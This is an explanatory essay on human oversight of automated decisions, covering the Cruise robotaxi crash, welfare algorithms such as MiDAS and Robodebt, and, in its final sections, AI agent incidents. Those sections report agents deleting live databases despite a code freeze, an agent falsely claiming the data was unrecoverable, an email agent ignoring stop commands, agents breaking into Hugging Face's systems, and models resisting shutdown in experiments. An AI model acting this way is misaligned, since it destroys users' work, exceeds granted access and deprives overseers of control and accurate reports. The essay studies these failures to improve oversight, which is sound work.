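Sources disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent stated in its summary that the robotaxi might not have avoided it even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's analysis that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented contact. A car at 18.4 mph needs about 4 metres to stop under hard braking, so the robotaxi had roughly 0.3 seconds to detect her and apply the brakes. A machine could react that quickly, but a remote worker would have needed far longer. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

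The dragging was a separate failure. The robotaxi's sensors had only a partial view of the pedestrian just before the impact, and the system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map it kept moving to find a place to stop.

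The car had reached a safe state, at least for her, but left it after a twentieth of a second and reached 7.7 mph with her trapped underneath. Her body resisted the car's motion, so one wheel turned differently from the others. The system treated this as a fault and stopped the car, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The car never recognised that a person was there, although a camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

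### What remote staff could see and stop

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona who did not watch each car continuously. The car sent them a three-second video of the collision, and they connected to its live video and sound within five seconds. According to notes from interviews that Cruise held eight to ten days later, one worker saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. Another saw the car "already pulling over to the side".

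Koopman takes this as a sign that remote staff knew about the dragging almost immediately, but the evidence is too weak to establish that. Quinn Emanuel could not verify the notes because one of the two workers declined to speak to the firm and the other did not reply. The workers could also have seen the car pulling over without realising that a person was under it. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

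Even a worker who understood the situation immediately could have done little. If they connected after five seconds and responded in 2.7 seconds, the average time for a takeover, their command would have reached the car about one second before it stopped by itself. Any video delay would have shortened that time.

Koopman argues that the car should have stayed where it was until remote staff had assessed the scene. They could then have vetoed its second movement, which is much easier than stopping a moving car. A worker has only seconds to stop a moving car, but a car that needs permission to move stays still if the worker responds slowly. Staff would also have had time to check the camera that showed the pedestrian's legs. Remote staff did later help keep the car still, after emergency crews asked them to over its communication link.

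Koopman also thinks a safety driver in the car would have prevented the dragging. That is plausible despite what happened in Tempe, because even a distracted driver would probably have felt the car run over someone. A driver who braked 2.7 seconds after the impact would have stopped the car within about a second after it started moving again.

Cruise's managers could also stop the whole fleet. The day after the crash, engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they could better detect people nearby or underneath. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, on 24 October.

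The department accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging when they met the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise tried to play the full video at the meeting, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and no one from Cruise explained what it showed. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company later agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false record. Regulators can order a fleet off the road only if they know what its cars have done, so the omission also weakened their ability to override it.

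### When the stopped car is the hazard

A car that stops to wait for help can be dangerous, just as a halted process plant can, because it may block an ambulance or stop where other drivers don't expect it. Before the San Francisco crash, Cruise's cars had repeatedly obstructed traffic and emergency crews, and in August 2023 a line of them blocked streets in the city's North Beach district. Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly after a collision. If so, an attempt to reduce frequent but usually minor obstructions made a rare collision much more harmful.

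A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that waiting for human help can cause problems when many cars do it at once. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit traffic lights that day. But requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

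In February 2026 Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once. But if all 43 cars needed help at once and each request took 30 seconds, the last would wait 21 minutes. A company that wants its cars to wait for a person has to have enough assistants for the busiest hour, or let the cars make more decisions alone when the queue is long. Letting them decide alone is reasonable at an unlit junction with good visibility, but not after a collision, when someone may be under the car.

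Remote staff can also give the wrong answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to federal investigators' preliminary findings, the assistant answered no, although the signals were on, and the car drove past the bus. The car had waited for a person, as Koopman recommends, but this didn't help because the person misjudged what the cameras showed.

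## Automated benefit and child-welfare decisions: overruling before and reversing after

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can check an automated risk score against the county's records before anyone acts on it, whereas the Waymo assistant who misjudged the school bus had only the car's cameras. The county gave staff the scoring tool in August 2016, and a fault then made it show wrong scores in some cases. This let researchers study whether experienced staff followed the tool's mistakes in real decisions.

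### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Hotline workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation, in which a social worker visits the family. If they decide wrongly, they can put a family through a needless investigation or leave a child in danger. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home and how likely the child is to be reported again. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case.

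Workers can go against the score in either direction. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

The fault came from database queries that returned zeros in place of the recorded values, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each worker saw with the score the model gave when rerun on the correct inputs. The recalculated scores aren't perfect, because the county sometimes learned more about the adults in a case after the call.

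Workers declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 34% of all cases with a mandatory flag. The difference is in the right direction, but a fuller analysis under the same title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), counted only 41 wrongly flagged cases. With a sample that small, the margin of error on the 43% is about 15 percentage points either way, so workers may have been no better at rejecting wrong flags than right ones. The later analysis also found weak evidence that wrong flags made workers more likely to investigate.

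The evidence is much stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have been flagged about as often whether the displayed score was high or low. In that same range, social workers went on to offer services to more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest, so the workers who chose to investigate were not just being cautious.

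The workers achieved this while still using the tool's scores. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the share of cases the workers investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that deserved a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among those that did not. The workers had also heard the call and could open the records system to see the history the tool had missed, and many had done the job before the tool existed. Most of the errors were also small, with only about 10% of scores off by more than five points.

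The fault did not affect cases at random, which weakens the experiment. Among cases that should have received the same score, the odds that workers investigated were about 1.7 times as high when the score was underestimated as when it was correct. If workers had only been correcting for the error, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. The fault therefore probably affected families whose risk was higher than the correct score indicated, and some of the workers' apparent skill at spotting errors may have been a response to obviously worrying calls.

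Workers' decisions also differed less by race than the tool's would have. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of other cases. If the county had investigated only the cases with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in updated county data. This shows that the power to overrule the tool changed who was investigated, though a smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better.

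None of these studies measured harm to children. An offer of services reflects another official's judgement, and is possible only for families that workers chose to investigate. If a worker wrongly dismissed a report, these data don't show what happened to the child, much as the bail data didn't show what detained defendants would have done if released.

Two randomised trials come closer to measuring harm. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm for some of 4,681 cases, and hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower than when workers decided without it. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which showing supervisors a risk score reduced later reports of maltreatment. Both trials compared decisions made with and without a score,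 so they are good evidence for giving staff the advice. But because the algorithm never decided alone, they can't show how many injuries were prevented by letting staff reject its advice.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without a human check

Michigan's unemployment agency let its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefit dishonestly. The class action over its errors covers people whom it wrongly found to have committed fraud between 1 October 2013 and 31 August 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the system accused tens of thousands of people. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions,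 and that it had made matters worse by automatically imposing large fines and penalties.

Robert Charette's 2018 article on MiDAS in *IEEE Spectrum* gives the results of the agency's own review. The fraud finding was wrong in 85% of the 40,195 cases that the software decided alone, and in 44% of another 22,589 cases in which staff had some part. This is one of the few comparisons of the same system with and without human involvement. It is not a fair test, because the agency did not choose at random which cases staff would see, and those cases may have been clearer. But even if staff involvement explains the whole difference, nearly half of the fraud findings in the cases they worked on were still wrong.

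Three men sued the state in 2015, as Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022) recounts, and it took seven years to reach a settlement. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the period of automated findings ended. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 3,000 plaintiffs would get back more than 100% of what the agency had wrongly taken. The settlement paid for hardship as well as economic loss, since someone who loses their income while out of work can fall behind on rent or debts in ways that a refund ten years later does not repair.

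The $20 million comes to about $6,700 per plaintiff before legal fees, but most of the people MiDAS wrongly accused were not plaintiffs. By the review's figures, the agency made about 44,000 wrong findings, so the settlement covered roughly 7% of them. Some of the people left out had lost no money, and the agency refunded others outside the lawsuit. A 2019 ruling by the state's supreme court also reduced the number who qualified, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). The judge who approved the deal congratulated the lawyers on a "100 percent settlement or better" for those they could represent, as MIRS reported in *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

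### Robodebt: a method that had no legal basis

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, some dating back to 2010. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's earnings figures covered longer periods. The scheme spread them evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

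Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The annual total of A$26,000 averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the false debt would be

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

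Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose earnings are steady, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

The department asked people to explain the discrepancy and recorded a debt if they did not provide enough information. It could then take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Under Robodebt, the person accused of owing money had to check the machine's output and might have needed payslips from years earlier, whereas in Allegheny County trained staff with access to full records did the checking.

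The Federal Court's judgment on the most recent settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. These sums can't be read as an error rate, because when the department recalculated some of the debts by a lawful method, it found that the person owed at least as much as it had taken. Those debts were still unlawful, because the department had no right to demand money from anyone on the basis of averaging alone.

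| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
| July 2015 | Robodebt begins |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member gives the first of five reasoned decisions that it is unlawful |
| November 2019 | Class action begins, and the scheme stops |
| June 2021 | Court approves a settlement of about A$112 million |
| July 2023 | A royal commission publishes its report |
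| June 2026 | Court approves a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million |

The legal warning came early enough for ministers to reject the scheme. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to the Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Ministers who might have refused the scheme therefore did not know what they were approving. The minister who proposed it knew it used averaging, however, and the royal commission found that he failed to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed.

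Once the scheme was running, people could challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to a minister's answer in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the commission found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of averaging for some or all of a debt. The department didn't cancel the method or the scheme, and it didn't appeal against the rulings. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, so by accepting each defeat the department avoided publicity that might have forced it to stop.

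The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who managed the appeals branch told the commission she had not read a key ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, and summarizing why people were winning their appeals would have taken far less work.

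The scheme continued for 32 months after the first of the five decisions, more than 60% of its life. Assuming the government raised the debts at a steady rate, stopping in March 2017 would have prevented about A$1.1 billion of them. The true figure could well be higher because, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme began as a pilot and the government expanded it in later budgets. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the scheme's final end later, to mid-2020, and credits the Federal Court, not the government of the time, with ending it.

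### What the Robodebt settlements repaid

The government refunded debts or reduced them to zero, and in 2022 it paid out the A$112 million from the first settlement. The royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. Two members of the class action used this evidence to seek an appeal, which led to the second settlement.

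The 2026 settlement provides up to A$475 million in compensation. People from whom the government took more than they owed can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible for a fixed payment can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual payments in mid-2028, some 13 years after the scheme began.

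Undoing the harm also costs money that never reaches the people harmed. The settlement allows up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, and A$35 million of the compensation goes to the company that funded the litigation. Together these could come to A$108.5 million, about a fifth of the settlement. A lawful calculation at the start would have avoided both this expense and the debts.

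In the severity equation, reversal subtracts the money returned, but it cannot undo the years of hardship, the illness or the deaths. The judge noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. The second settlement lets those close to them claim if the debt contributed materially to the death and the claimant suffered a psychiatric illness as a result. The judge called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing" and said that no amount of money could be adequate.

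### Why an appeal helps only those who make it

A hotline worker in Allegheny County who rejects a wrong score protects a family that may never know the score existed. An appeal works only if the person harmed knows about the decision, realises that it may be wrong, and has the time and confidence to challenge it. Without any wider correction, the harm that appeals undo is

people harmed × share who appeal × share of appeals that succeed × harm undone per success

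Suppose an agency wrongly bills 1,000 people A$2,000 each. If 5% appeal, 80% of them win, and each winner gets a full refund, the appeals return A$80,000 of the A$2 million. The agency could report that its appeal system corrects four errors in five, although 96% of the loss would remain.

Robodebt's figures are more extreme, with 424 tribunal cases, or about one for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt. This is not the full appeal rate, since others may have lost, given up or won at an earlier stage. But it shows how little a right of appeal can achieve when an agency treats every successful appeal as an isolated case. If the department had stopped using averaging after first losing a case and reopened its earlier decisions, one person's appeal could have protected hundreds of thousands of others.

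A class action partly solves this problem by acting for people who have not complained. But the second Robodebt settlement pays only those who registered. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who missed the deadline would lose the right to claim. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports about 125,000 registrations. Even if all of them qualify, they are fewer than three in ten of the 433,000. Any compensation left over goes back to the government. One objector told the court that the people Robodebt harmed, many of them poor or vulnerable, were unlikely to realise they had to register, especially as the first settlement had not required it.

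Whether an agency stops collecting while it considers an objection also matters. Michigan agreed to a separate US$55 million settlement for people whom it had ordered to repay benefits before it dealt with their protests or appeals. The State of Michigan's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes the fund for these claims. If an agency must suspend collection as soon as someone objects, the person keeps their money in the meantime. If it may keep collecting, an objection can at best lead to a refund, and someone living on benefits may not be able to wait for it.

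### Does requiring human oversight protect faulty systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring a person to approve each decision, an obvious remedy after MiDAS and Robodebt, can make things worse. Green examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

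Green first reviews research on how people use algorithmic advice and concludes that they can't reliably tell good advice from bad. This is consistent with the bail judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. He then argues that a rule requiring oversight lets agencies use algorithms that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. If officials trust an algorithm only because staff will frequently overrule it, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

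The rule also changes who takes the blame. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it described the output as only a second opinion for staff to review. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy work by investigators, though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Like Elish, Green objects that the people nearest the decision take the blame for choices their superiors made.

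Green is also sceptical of a right to human review after a decision, which many data protection laws include. The person harmed has to start the review, and many don't know how or can't afford to. Robodebt supports him on this point, and also shows that winning a review may change nothing for anyone else.

The Allegheny study is the best counterexample to the first step of Green's argument, and Green acknowledges that staff there overrode many of the algorithm's errors. It shows that people can catch a machine's mistakes in real, high-stakes work when they have independent information, time to look at it and experience of deciding without the machine, but it doesn't show that they usually can. Few agencies may meet all these conditions, and they may become harder to meet as staff who learned the job without the tool retire. The evidence is also good only for scores that were too low, not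 for cases that were wrongly flagged.

The Allegheny case gives Green some support on the second step. The county argued that the tool would have few unintended ill effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. This was partly true. Workers compensated for wrong scores in individual cases, but they do not seem to have discovered the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. A worker who sees a low score for a worrying family has reason to ignore it, but not to suspect a broken database query. Finding that kind of fault takes someone who compares scores across many cases.

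Green does not want to leave decisions to machines alone. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to publish a written justification, including evidence that any human oversight will work. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had been able to review the justification and it had won democratic approval. This would have been a serious obstacle for Robodebt, whose promoters got it through the Cabinet by leaving out the method it used. A caseworker told to approve debts based on averaged income would have been much less of an obstacle, because the arithmetic in each case was correct and the fault was in the rule.

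## AI agents: deleted data, ignored stop commands and an intrusion into another company

Officials had many chances to stop Robodebt because it ran for more than four years, but an AI agent can do damage in seconds. An agent consists of an AI model and a program called a harness, which connects the model to files, accounts and other software and carries out the actions the model selects. The person who assigns an agent a task may see only the result.

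| | Replit, July 2025 | OpenClaw, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agent deleted a live database | Agent deleted emails | Agent deleted a live database and its backups | Agents broke into another company's systems |
| Chance to stop it | None, because the user found out afterwards | Only at the computer running the agent | Almost none in nine seconds | Missed, because the agents' developer noticed days later |
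| What limited the harm | An earlier copy of the data | The user ended the program | Later recovery of the data | Nothing the developer did during the intrusion |

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's later message that it had deleted the whole database "without permission during an active code and action freeze". By Lemkin's account, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

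The agent also wrote that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost recoverable data. Users therefore need a way to check what can be recovered without asking the agent that caused the damage.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, whereas a technical boundary doesn't depend on the agent's compliance. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

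PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to the cloud provider Railway deleted the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. The request came from the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the company's systems. It used an access token issued for managing web domains, which also allowed it to delete live data.

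The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that PocketOS had lost months of data, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* says the company eventually recovered it. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. Lemkin could reverse the damage himself, but PocketOS seems to have needed help from its supplier.

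A faster stop button would have done little for PocketOS. Even if someone had shut the agent down after one second, it might have been too late, because Railway may already have received the request. The company needed either a veto before the deletion or a backup that the token couldn't delete. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2*, guidance from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends keeping backups on disconnected drives that the agent cannot access.

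In another case, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition. Wang and colleagues report that the agent's command bypassed the recycle bin and that attempts to recover the files largely failed. This loss was harder to reverse than either database deletion, although it affected only one user's drive.

### A stop command sent from a phone

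OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and direct by message. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox before connecting it to her main one. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

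The agent started deleting emails without her approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the software running the model replaces older text with a summary. Here the summary left out the condition that she had to approve every deletion. The fault had not appeared with her test inbox, probably because that inbox contained too little text to trigger compaction.

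Yue sent messages from her phone, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", as quoted by the Open Legal Blog Archive, but the deletions continued. In her post of 23 February, which appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. She ended the program there. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, and Wang and colleagues describe the deletions as irreversible. However, the AI Incident Database records only that the agent tried to delete emails.

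Yue noticed the fault, understood it and wanted to stop it. She lacked only a control that worked from where she was. If an agent deletes two emails a second, it deletes another 120 for each minute its user takes to reach the computer.

Sending a stop message, unlike ending the agent's program, relies on the agent to stop itself. The harness has to pass the message to the model, which may not happen until the current batch of actions is finished, and the model has to treat it as more important than the original task. In experiments, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason not to rely on their cooperation.

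Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation with the agent, for example by using a second device or asking an administrator. They also describe an Australian telecommunications firm whose incident-management bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot could prevent further visits but not recover the cost of earlier ones.

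### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates of the intrusion and of OpenAI's first sign of trouble come from Hindustan Times, and the other dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage.

| July 2026 | Event |
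|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

OpenAI had the authority to shut down the agents throughout the intrusion, but it acted a week after the intrusion ended. This was too late to reduce the harm to Hugging Face, though it may have prevented further harm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, but it had no control over the agents and could only defend its own systems.

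OpenAI has since tried to respond faster. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, staff must now pause the relevant activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Agents therefore no longer keep running through a slow or uncertain investigation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

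If such an alert had sounded when the intrusion began, the rule could have cut roughly two and a half days to about half an hour. But the rule limits only how long people take to decide and act after they receive an alert. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the intrusion to notice anything suspicious, and the 30-minute limit would have saved almost none of that time.

### How often users approve and interrupt agents

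Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each action, so they could veto any of them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, found that users give up much of this veto as they gain experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

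Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.) Someone who approves every action can object before it happens and has little reason to interrupt, while someone who has turned off approvals can only step in once the agent is working. Experienced users therefore seem to interrupt the agent during its work instead of vetoing actions beforehand, which need not mean that they trust it less.

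The Greek Courier's repost of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about this interpretation. The product started with approvals switched on, so some users may simply have taken time to set it up the way they preferred. People who kept using it may also have been more willing to trust it from the start.

The agent also worked alone for longer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the 99.9th-percentile stretch of work, which only about one in a thousand exceeded, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. It rose steadily across model releases, but should have jumped at each release if better models were the only cause.

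Letting users stop an agent, instead of having them approve each action beforehand, is reasonable when they can undo its mistakes. In the February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, or about eight in every 1,000. A user who had to approve only those could consider each one carefully. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognise in advance. A token meant for managing web domains turned out to be able to delete PocketOS's live data.

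Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) presents evidence that asking users to approve every action gives them little protection. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most commands are safe. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have one substantial decision to make instead of dozens of small ones.

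Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers to see whether people notice dangerous commands. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a program called a classifier sorts safe actions from risky ones and decides what to block. The full comparison can be calculated from the totals that Anthropic reports.

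| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people with the testers' average success rate would have to review about 7,400 commands to catch one dangerous command.

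Adding a tester's review to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to spot too, so multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes the safeguards are independent, would overstate the protection.

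The gap may be narrower in practice, because the testers had nothing to lose, while a developer might look more carefully at a command that could delete their own database. Anthropic also sells the product and has an interest in showing that it can run with fewer interruptions. The experiment used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks safe ones.

A wrongful block in auto mode usually causes little disruption. The agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block.

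Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

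Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Where the response to an agent's failure breaks down

Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures, using records up to June 2026. They identified 12 ways that interactions between people and agents go wrong, four of which concern what happens after an error. They counted an incident as low autonomy if the user was involved in each contribution the agent made, and as high autonomy if the agent made and carried out decisions itself.

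| What went wrong | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Someone could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Those affected could not undo or correct the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| All incidents in the study | 695 | 453 | 242 |

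An incident can appear in more than one row. PocketOS is an example of people having no time to intervene, and Yue's inbox is an example of a failed attempt to stop the agent.

Undetected errors outnumber the other three categories combined, which supports the earlier point that detection often matters more than a faster stop button. Many of them were errors in text, though. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report containing invented references, which an academic outside the firm found after publication. Errors can also spread when an agent's work goes straight into use. The coding agent Lovable wrote an access check that wrongly blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps were released with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

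Lack of time was the most common of the four problems in high-autonomy incidents, occurring in 22% of them, compared with about 1% of low-autonomy incidents. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences, because the databases contain only failures that became public. A difference in this direction would still be expected, because a person who must act on an agent's output has a chance to reject it first.

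The sample also misses some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230, or roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the classification is more reliable than the counts.

All 12 problems occurred at both levels of autonomy, and adding an approval step does not necessarily prevent them. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was using elevated access inherited from an engineer to fix a bug. This access let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems, so nobody had the chance to veto its changes. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

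### Why instructions can outlast the agent

An agent does much of its work by sending requests to other systems, such as an email server, a bank or a cloud provider. Once another system has accepted a request, it can carry it out even if the agent is shut down. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction before someone shuts the agent down. The business then has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete, and whether anyone can still stop it.

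Suppose an agent sends a bank 40 wrong payment instructions a minute, and the bank carries out each one after ten minutes. Staff stop the agent at minute 5, when the bank holds 200 instructions and has paid none. If they do nothing else, the bank pays all 200 by minute 15. If they cancel the remaining instructions at minute 12, the bank has already paid 80, and they prevent the other 120. If they cancel before minute 10, the bank pays none.

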